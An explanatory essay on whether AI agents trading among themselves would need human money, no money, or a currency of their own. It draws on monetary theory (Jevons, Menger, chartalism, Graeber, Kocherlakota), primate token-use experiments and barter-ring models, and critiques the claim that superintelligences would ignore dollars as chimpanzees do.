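# Would AI systems need human money, and might an AI economy create its own currency?

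## What money does, and three claims about AI and money

Money is whatever the members of an economy generally accept in payment, quote prices in and save. Nearly all of it today is human money, meaning currency that human institutions issue or enforce, such as dollars, and claims payable in that currency, such as bank deposits. Economists and anthropologists have long disagreed about why people accept money. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying or negotiating with little human direction, raise a new question in this debate. If these agents came to trade mostly with one another, it is unclear what use they would have for human money.

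Suppose AI systems entirely run two firms, one that makes chips and one that generates electricity. The chip maker needs power, and the generator needs chips for the computers that balance its grid, so they agree to trade a set number of chips each month for a set number of megawatt-hours. If nobody at either firm eats, pays rent or saves for old age, why would either firm want dollars?

Neither would need money for that one swap. A problem arises when the generator has all the chips it can use and needs copper wire. The chip maker has no wire, and the wire maker may not need chips.

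### What money is for

In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), the English economist William Stanley Jevons described this difficulty as the lack of a "double coincidence". Barter works only if each party has what the other wants, a condition economists now call the double coincidence of wants. Jevons's example was a Paris singer, Mademoiselle Zélie, who gave a concert in the Society Islands for a third of the takings. Her share was three pigs, twenty-three turkeys, forty-four chickens, five thousand coconuts and a large quantity of fruit. It might have sold for four thousand francs in Paris, but coins were scarce on the islands and she could neither sell it nor eat it all, so she fed the fruit to the pigs.

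A medium of exchange avoids this problem. It is something people accept in payment because they expect others to accept it in turn. The chip maker can sell chips to anyone who wants them and pay the generator with the proceeds, which the generator can then use to buy wire. Money is also easy to divide. A chip maker cannot pay for a minute of electricity with part of a processor, just as Jevons's tailor cannot pay for a loaf with part of a coat.

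Money also serves as a unit of account, the measure in which people state prices and debts. Without one, traders must quote every good against every other good. Among *n* goods there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such ratios, which makes 4,950 for Jevons's hundred articles and about fifty million for ten thousand. The ratios must also be consistent, or a trader can profit by exchanging one good for a series of others and then back again. If one good serves as the measure, *n* − 1 prices are enough. This is a bookkeeping problem, and probably the easiest of barter's problems for computers to handle.

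Finally, money is a store of value, which means people can hold it now and spend it later without it losing much of its worth. In a 2024 column in the Taipei Times, the economist Jean-Pierre Landau compares holding money to holding an option because it keeps choices open when the future is uncertain, which is why people want more of it in a crisis.

Different things can serve these functions. The anthropologist David Graeber points out in *Debt* (2011) that Europeans kept accounts in Charlemagne's pounds, shillings and pence for more than 800 years, although his coins had vanished and he had never struck a silver pound. Graeber also recounts that people in ancient Mesopotamia calculated debts in silver but mostly paid them in barley or whatever else was handy. So AI firms might quote prices in dollars and settle in something else, or the reverse.

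### Why anyone accepts a useless token

The Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), found it strange that people hand over useful goods for "little metal disks apparently useless as such". He started his explanation with the fact that some goods are easier to sell than others. Someone with a stock of corn can sell it at almost any moment for close to what he paid, while someone who has to sell an astronomical instrument today will take a heavy loss. The larger the loss, the less saleable the good. People who bring hard-to-sell goods to market therefore benefit from trading them for more saleable ones, even ones they have no use for, because those are easier to exchange for what they want. A few shrewd traders do this first, and others copy them after seeing them prosper. Each imitator makes the favoured good easier to pass on, until everybody accepts it. "Money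 has not been generated by law," Menger wrote, though he acknowledged that states had improved it by minting reliable coins and fixing legal standards.

In this account, a trader could use money even if it paid no taxes and no court recognised it as a person. It would need only a good to sell and some idea of what its partners will accept. Which money it ends up using depends on who those partners are. Among human sellers it would take dollars, because nothing else is as easy to pass on. The most saleable good among machines might be something else, possibly compute (computing capacity).

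Menger's story begins in a barter economy, but his critics object that the historical and ethnographic record contains hardly any. Graeber calls the story a myth. The dispute is still unsettled. In *Has the barter theory of the origins of money been rejected?*, the economist Georgy Ganev (2025) concludes that it has not. The most useful contribution for the AI case is *The Trade Theory of Money*, by the archaeologist Mikael Fauvelle (2025). Fauvelle concedes that neighbours rarely barter, since they will meet again and can rely on favours and debts. But he argues that money arose in trade between strangers and across borders, where people cannot count on meeting again.

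His best example is western North America, where Indigenous peoples used strings of shell beads as money for over a thousand years before Europeans arrived. The beads travelled more than 600 kilometres, through one of the most linguistically diverse regions in the world, without a state to back them. European visitors saw people buy food and blankets with them, and in the early nineteenth century one sailor reported that two and a half hand-widths of beads were worth one Spanish real. Fauvelle's other example, bronze ingots and fragments in prehistoric Europe, is less certain, because nobody left a description of how people used them and some archaeologists think the hoards were buried for ritual reasons. But the shell beads are enough to show that traders can arrive at a common money without a common law or ruler.

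The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued instead, in *The State Theory of Money* (1905), that "money is a creature of law". A state's money is whatever its own pay offices will accept, whether silver or paper. On this view, foreign money is just another commodity with a price. Knapp's successors, the chartalists, explain money mainly through taxation. *Alternative Approaches to Money*, by the economist L. Randall Wray (2010), summarises their view as "taxes drive money". The state imposes a tax and takes payment only in its own tokens. People who owe the tax offer goods and work to get the tokens. People who owe nothing then accept them too, because they know they can pass them on.

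Colonial governments did this deliberately. Graeber relates that after the conquest of Madagascar, the French general Gallieni imposed a head tax payable only in newly issued Malagasy francs, and farmers had to sell part of their rice crop to get them. There is older evidence too. According to the University at Albany, a study by its researcher Rosenswig found that officials in England, China and the Maya world independently adopted notched tally sticks to record and cancel taxes or tribute.

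On Wray's version of the theory, an untaxed AI would still have reason to accept dollars as long as taxed people had things it wanted. Wray holds that taxes are sufficient to make people want a currency, adds that he need not show they are necessary, and expects many people to accept dollars without thinking about tax. Dollars would lose the support of taxes only within a group of traders who owed no tax and never dealt with anyone who did. The theory also implies that a government that could tax AI firms in dollars would make them need dollars, much as Gallieni did with the rice farmers.

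The theory therefore depends on the power to collect taxes, and Wray grants that this power sometimes fails. People have refused a sovereign's coins even when the penalty was having a hot coin burned into the forehead. Other economists reject the theory outright. One reply to Wray, *Is It Money Because It Is Redeemed in Tax Payments?*, argues that tax debts are neither sufficient nor necessary to make something money.

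Graeber himself prefers a credit theory, on which money began as debt that people could pass on. In his parable, Henry takes a pair of shoes from Joshua and gives him an IOU. Joshua uses it to settle what he owes Sheila, and Sheila uses it to buy shoes from Edith. As long as everyone trusts Henry, the IOU can circulate around town for years, and nobody ever has to collect on it. Something like this happened in 1950s Hong Kong, where a British soldier found one of his own cheques on a shop counter six months after he had written it, covered with about forty small Chinese endorsements. In *Money in the modern economy* (2014), the Bank of England economists McLeay, Radia and Thomas describe modern money, too, as a type of IOU that everyone trusts others to accept. Most of it consists of deposits that commercial banks create.

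A trader without legal standing fares worst here. A dollar in a bank is a claim on the bank, and a creditor that no court recognises cannot sue for it. Such a trader would have to rely on the bank's goodwill or have a human or company hold the account. It might instead issue its own IOUs, but Graeber thinks private IOUs work only where people can keep track of one another, as in a village or a network of merchants. He notes that most English shopkeepers' tokens never circulated beyond a few blocks. Software may be able to keep track of far more partners than a merchant could, which would loosen that limit. But a debtor is a bad risk if its owner can switch it off or it can return under a new name. Graeber finds that, over the long run, credit has dominated in periods of relative peace and trust, and gold and silver in periods of plunder, because a seller who takes gold need not trust the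 buyer.

More than one of these accounts could be true. Fauvelle, for example, thinks people invented money several times and by different routes. None of the accounts implies that a trader needs dollars merely because it trades.

### Three claims that often run together

People who doubt that AIs would want dollars may have any of these claims in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

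- AIs would not need human money. This is the *no-dollars claim*, and it is what people mean when they remark that an AI would have as little use for dollars as a chimpanzee has.
- AIs would need no money at all. Call it the *moneyless claim*.
- AIs would have money of their own. This is the *machine-currency claim*, a machine currency being one that AI systems create or adopt for trade among themselves.

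Landau's column clearly states the moneyless claim. He imagines machines that carry out all economic activity, credit and debit each other's accounts, and enforce every contract automatically, so that nobody ever defaults. An AI with complete information and unlimited processing power might then have no use for money. On this view, people need money because they lack information and break promises, and a good enough computer would solve both problems. It would match a wire maker that wants electricity, a generator that wants wire and a chip maker that wants power, and arrange all the deliveries at once. Jevons noticed a faint version of this in his own day. The newspaper *The Exchange and Mart* printed offers such as some old coins and a bicycle for a good concertina, and he judged from its circulation that print could sometimes bring about the double coincidence of wants.

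Anyone who expects a machine currency has to deny that AI will completely remove the problems money solves. *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, by the writer Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas, argues that AI agents will still need money, meaning some common medium of exchange and not dollars in particular. One can accept that argument and still think agents could do without dollars.

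The moneyless claim and the machine-currency claim cannot both be true of the same economy, at least not for the reasons people give, because AIs would need a currency of their own only if they couldn't match all their wants directly. Yet each claim supports the no-dollars claim. The moneyless claim entails it, since a trader that needs no money needs no dollars. The machine-currency claim gives weaker support, because a group can have its own money and still need someone else's. Bead users, for example, had to get Spanish coin to buy from a seller who took nothing else. A machine currency would remove the need for dollars only if AIs could buy everything they wanted with it, or at least swap it for dollars whenever they had to.

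The moneyless claim and the machine-currency claim can't both be true, so somebody who gives the first a 20 per cent chance and the second 30 per cent can give the no-dollars claim 50 per cent. But evidence for one doesn't support the other. Evidence that AI agents barter very well raises the probability of the moneyless claim and should lower that of the machine-currency claim. Both claims also leave out the possibility that AIs need money and keep using dollars.

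AI systems might also keep using dollars without needing them, because on Menger's reasoning a money that everyone already accepts is worth accepting for that reason alone. An AI system uses human money if it holds and spends it, but needs it only if it couldn't get what it wants otherwise, or could do so only with much more difficulty. Wray mentions that the United States Treasury accepted foreign coin for taxes and duties until well into the nineteenth century, which doesn't show that it could have accepted nothing else. Similarly, an AI agent's use of dollars for payment is weak evidence that it needs them.

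The answer also depends on the kind of AI. An agent that buys office supplies for a human employer needs dollars because the suppliers do, and it has no wants of its own that matter here. The bolder versions of all these claims concern superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks. The number of superintelligences then matters a great deal. If one AI, or many copies with one goal, had no serious rival, it would have no equal to trade with. It could allocate chips and electricity by plan, as a firm moves parts between its own workshops. Landau's moneyless world is much closer to this than to a market, and he compares it to communist central planning. Several superintelligences with different goals might want to trade, and however intelligent they were, one could still have chips to offer when another wanted wire.

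## The chimpanzee analogy, premise by premise

Superintelligences that traded chips for copper wire would not have to do it in dollars. People who think they wouldn't often give a quick reason, which is that chimpanzees have no use for dollars either. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Money works only among those who share the convention of accepting it.
2. Chimpanzees live alongside human money and ignore it, because they do not share the convention.
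3. Superintelligent AIs would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to chimpanzees.
4. So superintelligent AIs would ignore human money and organise their dealings in ways that humans cannot foresee.

The argument doesn't seem to have a single author. It appears more often as a passing remark than as a developed case, and the writers who come closest to making it each supply a different part.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that money is a convention. In a 2024 interview with Bruce Edwards for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he called it a fiction with no objective value. Nobody can eat a banknote, but a stranger will give bread for one because everybody believes the same story about it. If people stop believing, the money collapses. Harari thinks such stories allow millions of strangers to cooperate, whereas chimpanzees cooperate only in very small numbers. He also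 thinks AI can make up such stories. Humans have invented every financial device so far, and he expects AIs to start inventing their own. At Davos in January 2026, he listed money among the things AI can create and compared humans to horses, which cannot understand human systems, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

This view doesn't imply that AIs would ignore dollars. An AI can learn the story of the dollar as easily as any other story. Like Menger's traders, it wouldn't have to believe the story as long as the next seller took dollars. The AIs Harari describes could use human money, invent their own, or do both.

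In the interview with Edwards, Harari also describes another way money could become unnecessary. He uses Google all day without paying it anything, because he gets information from Google and Google gets information about him. If people could buy goods and services with information, he argues, they would not need money, and wealth would be measured in petabytes instead of dollars. That could apply to AIs as much as to people. But Google is a weak example, since it sells advertising for dollars and pays its staff in dollars. Swapping personal information for search results is also barter, which works only if each side wants what the other has, and a power company may not want anyone's search history.

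The boldest version of the argument comes from a reader's comment on Rohit Krishnan's post about an experiment in which AI agents traded with one another. The reader wrote that intelligence can exceed the human level, and that the preferences and working habits of superhuman agents would differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of wild animals. The reader imagined gorillas demanding to know how humans could work together without organising back scratches, a question that real gorillas could not even formulate, let alone understand the answer to. The reader compared studying today's AI agents to gorillas putting human babies in a room and finding that high fives worked better than back scratches, which would tell the gorillas nothing about how human adults run an economy.

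### Which side the chimpanzee is on

The chimpanzee and gorilla versions look alike but run in opposite directions. In the chimpanzee version, an AI would have as little use for dollars as a chimpanzee has, so the AI takes the chimpanzee's place and ignores the money of a more intelligent species. But the premise about superintelligence puts the AI in the human's place, as the gorilla version correctly does. If AIs will be to us as we are to chimpanzees, the relevant comparison is how humans treat whatever chimpanzees use to get things from one another, not how chimpanzees treat dollars.

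A chimpanzee and an AI would ignore dollars for different reasons. A chimpanzee can't grasp what a dollar is for, and no shop would serve it even if it could. Language models can already explain what a dollar is, and an agent with access to an account can spend one. If such an AI ignored dollars, it would be because it wanted nothing they buy or had something better to pay with.

Humans reject back scratches as money for the second of these reasons. We understand them, but nobody can save them up or pass them on to a third party, so they make a poor medium of exchange. Dollars can be both saved and passed on. The analogy extends from gorillas to AIs only if dollars would seem as clumsy to an AI as back scratches seem to a human. That might be true, but it would depend on dollars having some flaw, and a gap in intelligence is not by itself evidence that they have one.

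The two cases also differ in their history. People build AI systems, train them on human writing and put them to work for firms that already keep their accounts in dollars. A superintelligence that came out of this process would start with customers, contracts and bank balances. It could abandon them later, but it would need a reason to. Early humans inherited no working chimpanzee economy that they could keep or abandon.

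### Tokens that humans redeem

The premise that chimpanzees ignore money is also weaker than it sounds. They ignore dollars, which nobody redeems for them, but since the 1930s psychologists have given apes and monkeys tokens they can exchange for rewards, and the animals have generally used them readily.

John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip. A 1947 article in the magazine Natural History called the machine the "Chimp-O-Mat" and reported that some of the apes caught on very quickly. Wolfe's chimpanzees learned which tokens the machine would take and could tell tokens apart by how much food each one bought (Beran and Parrish, 2021, *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*). John Cowles reported in 1937 that chimpanzees would learn new tasks when rewarded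 only with tokens, which they later exchanged for food.

In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces from *Cumulative Record*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner recalls that some writers took chimpanzees' use of poker chips as a sign of higher mental processes. He trained a rat to do something similar to show that simple conditioning could explain the behaviour. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Chimps and tools*, likewise regards the chimpanzee's token as a tool for getting food, no more a currency than a twig used to fish out termites. Who is right hardly matters for the no-dollars claim, because an animal that works a slot machine out of habit still has a use for chips as long as the machine has grapes in it.

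Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) went further in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* and set up a small market for capuchin monkeys. A monkey began each session with a budget of twelve aluminium discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of its chamber, each showing a dish of food in one hand and holding out the other hand empty. The monkey put a disc in the empty hand of whichever experimenter it preferred and got that experimenter's food.

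Three monkeys first settled into a steady split of their discs between apple and a second food, either grapes or gelatin. The experimenters then halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per disc, and cut the budget to nine or ten discs so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before. An economist would expect a shopper in this position to buy more apple, and all three monkeys did. That alone is weak evidence, because a monkey that ignored prices would also have ended up with more apple. A change in how a monkey divided its discs is better evidence. One monkey raised the share it spent on apple from 47 to 69 per cent, and another from 42 to 64 per cent. The third kept spending about half and may not have noticed the price change.

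Five monkeys took part in later tests with gambles. In 87 per cent of trades, they chose an experimenter who gave either one or two pieces of apple, at even odds, over one who always gave a single piece. They also cared how experimenters presented an offer. When both experimenters gave one or two pieces at even odds, 71 per cent of the time the monkeys chose the one who showed one piece and sometimes added another over the one who showed two and sometimes took one away. People show much the same dislike of losses.

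So capuchins can spend tokens in a recognisably human way. But the experimenters handed out the discs, set the prices and supplied the food, and each monkey traded alone, away from its group. *No Monkey Business*, an essay by alfredohs, observes that the discs' value depended entirely on the humans. It also retells the best-known story about these monkeys, which Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt published in the New York Times in 2005. A male gave a female a disc, the two mated, and she spent the disc on a grape. The essay cautions that nobody knows what actually happened between them, and it was far from a regular event. Even if it was a payment, the disc was worth having only because a human would give a grape for it.

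Capuchins can also accept a useless object in order to trade it for something else, as Menger's traders do. According to ENS, a Paris research university, Francesca De Petrillo and her colleagues gave capuchins a food that they could swap for a token, which they could then swap for a better food. The monkeys made both swaps, but only when the first food was much worse than the second.

They are less good at working out the total value of a set of tokens. In one experiment that Beran and Parrish review, ten capuchins chose between one token worth three pieces of food and up to five tokens worth one piece each. Four monkeys chose whichever option was worth more food. Another four kept choosing the three-piece token even against five single-piece tokens, and the remaining two preferred the option with more tokens even when it was worth less.

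Beran and Parrish think tokens count as currency only if users agree on what they are worth and expect that value to last. Users must also save tokens for later and spend them on almost anything, with strangers as well as familiar partners. Beran and Parrish conclude that no token system in primates meets this standard. They leave open whether primates are incapable of it or have never had enough reason to learn, and suggest that animals might do better if they needed tokens for many daily activities, as people do. Addessi, Beran and colleagues (2020), in *Are the roots of human economic systems shared with non-human primates?*, think the gap between human and primate economies may be one of degree. They suspect that primates have many of the necessary abilities but struggle to combine several pieces of information at once. A superintelligence would be unlikely to have that difficulty.

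### Trade without an experimenter

All these systems had a human on the other side of the counter. The harder test is whether animals will trade with one another.

Brosnan and Beran (2009), in *Trading Behavior Between Conspecifics in Chimpanzees, Pan Troglodytes*, gave chimpanzees about as good a chance to trade with each other as anyone could. Sherman, Lana and Panzee had learned since infancy to use symbols that stood for words. Each token carried the symbol for a food, and a chimpanzee could exchange it with an experimenter for that food if it was available. The chimpanzees sat in pairs, separated by a mesh, and could pass tokens under it.

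For much of the study, the experimenters redeemed tokens only after each chimpanzee had passed one to its partner. In one of these tests, each animal held one token that it needed and one that its partner needed. Sherman gave away the right one 98 per cent of the time and Lana 72 per cent. Panzee almost always gave away the token she needed herself, apparently because she couldn't take her attention off it.

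Then the experimenters dropped the rule. Sherman and Lana each received four tokens, two matching the food in front of them and two matching the food in front of their partner. They could both have doubled their food by swapping the tokens they couldn't use, and half of their moves should then have been trades. Instead, about four in five were attempts to redeem tokens with the experimenter, often for food they did not have. Most of the few trades took place in the first of the two sessions, perhaps before the chimpanzees realised that nobody would make them trade any more.

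Brosnan and Beran suspect that the problem was trust. A chimpanzee that passes a token under the mesh cannot be sure of getting one back, and the risk may have seemed too great once the experimenter stopped enforcing the swap. The researchers add that the law protects most human trade, and that barter might be much less common without it. They also suggest that the chimpanzees may have been unable to keep both their own needs and their partner's in mind.

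An earlier study, *Chimpanzee Autarky* (Brosnan, Grady and colleagues, 2008), also points to trust. Fourteen chimpanzees bartered food with humans. Ten, in Texas, got thirty pieces of a food at a time and could exchange each piece for a grape. They gave up 93 per cent of their carrots, 52 per cent of their cucumber and only 2 per cent of their apple, even though they picked grapes over apple 79 per cent of the time when offered a direct choice. The other four had grown up with intensive training at Georgia State University and behaved in much the same way. They always preferred M&Ms to sweet potato but traded only 63 per cent of their sweet potato for them.

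Brosnan and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be right. The first is that chimpanzees risk the food in their hands only for a large gain, because a partner might run off with both goods. This caution may be ingrained enough to persist even with human experimenters who never cheated. The second is that chimpanzees respect possession but have no notion of ownership. A chimpanzee can defend what it is holding, but it can't leave a pile of fruit to look for a buyer, because the others won't treat the fruit as its property.

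Apes sometimes pass tokens to one another. *Token transfers among great apes* (2009) reports 328 transfers among bonobos and 264 among orangutans, against five among chimpanzees and four among gorillas, but no sign that the apes kept track of who owed what. In another experiment, a pair of orangutans did manage balanced exchanges. In the 1970s, Sherman and another young male learned to hand each other the tools they needed to reach food, and they went on sharing the food after the experimenters stopped rewarding the one who supplied the tool. These exchanges were between two animals that knew each other well, and in no case did a token go on circulating through a group.

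Chimpanzees seem to lack secure ownership and a way to hold partners to their side of a deal. A group of very intelligent AIs could lack these too, a possibility the chimpanzee analogy leaves out. Intelligence would help them keep records and spot cheats, but a superintelligence that couldn't trust its trading partners would have the same reason as Sherman to keep its tokens to itself. If it could rely on courts and banks to enforce a deal in dollars, it might well prefer to use dollars.

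### The monkeys of Uluwatu

The long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu Temple in Bali have come closest of any animals to keeping a token system going. They steal glasses, hats, shoes and phones from visitors and return them for food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed them on 273 days for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*. Temple staff usually do the bargaining, offering raw eggs, crackers and small bags of fruit. No researcher trained the monkeys to barter, and they have probably passed the practice down the generations for at least 30 years.

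This behavior takes years to master. Juveniles completed 72 per cent of their attempted exchanges and adults 92 per cent. Adults are also better at choosing what to steal. People nearly always bargain for a phone or a pair of glasses but seldom for an empty camera bag. When experimenters laid out a hat or a shoe beside glasses or a phone, adults took the more valuable item in 70 of 80 trials, while juveniles did so in only 45. Older monkeys also waited for more food before giving up a more valuable object.

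Leca and colleagues think this may be the first token economy that free-ranging animals have maintained as part of their culture. "Economy" may be too strong a word, because the food is the payment and the stolen sunglasses are closer to a hostage than to money. The macaques do their part without training, unlike the laboratory capuchins, but the exchange also depends on people. *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* describes a monkey holding on to the object until a human offers food for it. If people stopped offering food, a stolen phone would be of little use to a macaque.

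The people at Uluwatu are more intelligent than the monkeys and have money, but they trade eggs because that is what the monkeys accept. Experimenters reward chimpanzees with grapes for the same reason. Humans can ignore what animals value only if they want nothing from the animals or can take it without trading. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that wanted something from people, and did not take it by force or fraud, would have to offer something people accept, which at present mostly means dollars.

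### An argument that is hard to test

The reader who brought up the gorillas on Rohit Krishnan's blog concedes that the argument is "arguably unfalsifiable". If superhuman AIs would organise themselves in ways we cannot imagine, no experiment with today's agents could refute the argument, because its defenders could always reply that those agents weren't intelligent enough. The reader answers that a claim can be unfalsifiable and still be true, or worth worrying about.

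That is fair, but it only gives us a reason not to rule the claim out. Gorillas could not have tested a prediction about stock exchanges, and stock exchanges exist anyway. Gorillas who guessed that humans would trade in some unimaginable way would have been right, but they would have had no better reason to guess that than to guess that humans would not trade at all.

Appeals to the unimaginable also make it harder to conclude that AIs will ignore human money. Conitzer, in *Ant aligned humans*, worries that human concepts may be too limited to usefully guide a superintelligence, much as an ant's would be too limited to guide us. If so, they may also be too limited for us to predict that it would have no use for dollars.

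A weaker form of the argument can be tested. If greater intelligence makes human money less useful, more capable AI agents should rely on it less when they are free to choose. Researchers could give a series of increasingly capable models the same trading task, let them settle in dollars, goods or their own tokens, and see whether the stronger models use dollars less. The results would not force the gorilla reader to concede, because the trend might change beyond the range tested. But a steady decline in dollar use would make the no-dollars claim more likely, and no decline should make its supporters less confident.

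The comparison is most persuasive about dealings among AIs themselves. When humans pay each other, they don't ask what gorillas would accept, and superintelligences paying each other might not care what humans accept. Being surrounded by money also doesn't make anyone need it. A zoo chimpanzee lives among ticket sales and never needs a coin because its keepers feed it, but the keepers have to buy the fruit. An AI whose owner pays for its electricity is in much the same position. Without the owner, it would have to pay for the electricity itself or generate its own.

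## When a society of AIs would need any money at all

An AI that generated its own electricity would still need copper, and another AI might own the mine. According to the moneyless claim, these two AIs and thousands of others could trade without money. Monetary theorists have worked out fairly exactly when that is possible. *Is Money Essential?* (Jiang, Norman and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions that must all hold before money can improve on what traders could manage without it. Barter must leave some worthwhile trades undone, because two traders rarely each have what the other wants. Traders must be unable to bind themselves to keep their promises. They must also know only part of what others have done. The theory also assumes that there are several agents with different goals and that resources are scarce. If AI removed even one of these conditions, the usual case for money would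 fail.

### A hundred traders in rings

Suppose 100 AI agents each hold one good, and each wants a good that another agent holds. No two want the same good, and the wants are otherwise random. Two agents can swap directly only if each wants what the other holds, and the chance that a given agent has such a partner is about 1 in 100. On average, about one of the 100 agents can make a direct swap. Because each swap involves two agents, nobody can swap in about six out of ten such markets.

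Now suppose a computer has a list of what every agent holds and wants. It picks an agent, finds who holds the good that agent wants, then finds who holds the good the second agent wants, and so on. Because no two agents want the same good, the search must eventually return to the first agent, forming a ring. Each agent in the ring gives its good to the agent that wants it. The computer then repeats the process with an agent that isn't yet in a ring. After 100 look-ups, it has sorted all 100 agents into rings, usually about four, and each agent gets what it wants without money.

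*Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* (Ostroy and Starr, 1974) proves a more general result for a model in which everyone already knows the prices, each trader meets every other trader once, and nobody hands over more value than they receive. Any pattern of wants breaks down into rings like these if each trader's purchases are worth as much as its sales and total demand matches total supply. A coordinator who knew everything could therefore fill every want in a single round of meetings.

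Their illustration is a travelling scholar who pays for a hotel room with a copy of his textbook. The hotel keeper trades the book for soap, and the book then passes through a soap distributor, a detergent maker, a shareholder and the shareholder's son before it reaches a student who needs it for a course. The hotel keeper will take the book only if he knows that his soap distributor's supplier will take it too. Ostroy and Starr proved that if each pair of traders knows only its own wants and past trades, no trading rule can fill every want in one round in every economy. If everyone holds enough of some money, a rule can do this even when two traders know only what each of them still wants to buy and sell.

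So money replaces a coordinator who sees everything, and a network of AIs might be able to supply the coordinator instead.

### What breaks the rings

Long rings fail easily. In the example, the average agent belongs to a ring of about fifty. If each member has a 99 per cent chance of delivering, the chance that all fifty deliver is only about 60 per cent. The members could agree that nobody delivers until everyone is ready, but then one failure cancels fifty trades. If they deliver in turn, an agent may hand over its good and get nothing in return.

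One precaution is to limit the length of the rings, as in the markets that Emek and Shpiro (2024) study in *Barter Exchange with Bounded Trading Cycles*. In the example, a limit of ten would serve only about nine of the hundred agents, because on average about one agent is in a ring of two, about one in a ring of three, and so on. A token works for a ring of any length, and nobody needs to know the length. One agent spends it on the good it wants, and the seller spends it on the next good. If a supplier fails to deliver, the agent still has the token and can look for another supplier.

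The computer also has to find out what everyone wants, and agents may lie to get a better deal. *Mechanisms for Trading Durable Goods* (2021) examines barter networks in which the same item can change hands several times. If agents want up to *l* items each, a rule under which they do best by being honest can guarantee at most roughly 2/*l* of the best possible result, or about a fifth when *l* is ten. The paper therefore suggests that barter networks include some form of money, and notes that many barter apps already use vouchers. The limit describes the worst case, so ordinary markets may do better, and it would disappear if AIs could check one another's wants directly.

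Barter is also harder when goods differ in value. Suppose a generator supplies a chip maker, the chip maker supplies a wire maker, and the wire maker supplies the generator, but the chips are worth three times as much as the electricity or the wire. If the chips come in small lots, the chip maker can send a third of them and trade the rest elsewhere. If it is selling a single item that can't be divided, it will be owed the difference. A debt also arises if the wire won't be ready until March, so barter across time tends to turn into credit. Unless the debt is for a particular good, the parties need a unit of account to record it, even if they don't use a token.

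Without money, agents would also have to do far more searching. Krishnan and Imas credit the economists Rafael Guthmann and Brian Albrecht with showing that matching wants becomes so complex as a market grows that even basic transactions are practically impossible in a market of moderate size. Krishnan and Imas roughly estimate that the work of pairwise bargaining among *n* agents grows as *n*², and that bargaining among many parties might grow as *n*!, the number of ways of putting *n* things in order. For ten agents, *n*² is 100 and *n*! is more than 3.6 million. With money and an exchange, the work grows only in proportion to *n*.

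Yet the computer in the ring example needed only 100 look-ups, partly because it could see all the wants. Agents who can't see each other's wants might have to consider an enormous number of possible deals. The example is also unusually simple, since each agent wants exactly one thing and nobody else wants it. In more complicated markets, the problem can be hard even for a computer that sees all the wants. *On the computational complexity of the maximum trade problem* considers traders who propose swaps of specified quantities, and proves that arranging the largest possible number of trades is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

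NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and the exact best answer. It doesn't prevent a computer from quickly finding a very good arrangement of trades in an ordinary market, and a society of AIs would only need an arrangement at least as good as money would produce. *Life in a moneyless society*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, therefore overstates the problem when it asserts that a few hundred people bartering a handful of goods would overwhelm the most powerful supercomputers.

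AIs that could manage without money might still choose it because it makes trade simpler. *Money as Minimal Complexity* (Dubey, Sahi and Shubik, 2015) compares ways of connecting markets by how long it takes to turn one good into another and how much information a trader needs to work out their relative price. Three designs come out simplest: a market for every pair of goods, a cycle in which each good trades only for the next, and a star in which every good trades for one central good. With enough goods, only the star still counts as simplest. For ten thousand goods, a market for every pair would mean about fifty million markets. A cycle would need only ten thousand, but a trade could take thousands of steps. A star needs 9,999 markets and never more than two steps, and the good at its centre is money. Computers can cope with far more markets than people can, though, so AIs might decide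 to accept the extra complexity of trading without money.

### Money as a record of who has given what

The remaining weakness of the rings is that members can default. If AIs could bind themselves to keep their promises, they could agree in advance to produce whenever someone asked, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this would work without money. If they can't, each will be tempted to take what others produce without producing anything in return.

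Money deals with the temptation by making agents earn before they spend. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota showed in *Money is Memory* (1996) that a good enough record could do the same. He proved that when nobody can commit to anything, a group can achieve with memory whatever it can achieve with money. Memory here means that each agent knows the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or indirectly.

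Kocherlakota's version for general readers, *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (1998), starts with John, who has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, so he pays John in money, which John uses to buy bananas from George. Kocherlakota treats this as a chain of gifts. John gives Paul apples, and the money is just evidence for George that John has done his part and should get something in return. If George could look up what John had done, he wouldn't need to see any money.

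To turn this into a proof, Kocherlakota takes an economy with money, removes the money and gives everyone a complete record of past transactions. Each agent now has an imaginary balance, which rises when it gives something and falls when it receives something. Everyone gives to those whose balance is high enough, just as they would have sold to those with enough cash. An agent that refuses to give gets no credit and so can't receive later. The incentives are the same as before, and no court has to enforce anything. Money can't always replace a record, though, because a record can contain more information. A supplier who saw the whole history could be lenient with an AI that ran short because its power station failed, and strict with one that had refused to contribute.

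A perfect ledger that all AIs could read would therefore make tokens unnecessary, but AIs might still need money, at least as most people use the word. If every agent will supply goods in return for a higher balance, the balances work much like bank deposits, which are also entries in a record. AIs would be moneyless in a stronger sense only if they responded directly to one another's histories, without reducing them to a number that an agent could earn and spend. Much of the disagreement over whether AIs will "have money" may be about which of these arrangements to call money.

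The ledger would have to be very good. The only penalty in Kocherlakota's system is losing future gifts, so an AI that can shut down or change its name is as risky to trade with as it would be under IOUs. Keeping records also takes resources. According to *Money and its Institutional Substitutes*, groups can make exchange easier by setting up ways to publish and account for trading histories, but as they grow they move through several such arrangements and end up using money. AIs could keep and search these histories with far less effort than people can, which should let much larger groups manage without money.

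A complete record can also do harm. Kocherlakota gives the example of someone with an inherited risk of heart disease. An insurer that could see all of that person's medical purchases might work out the risk and refuse to insure them, but it would learn almost nothing from how much money they hold. Before knowing their own risk, everyone might have preferred that insurers couldn't see such records.

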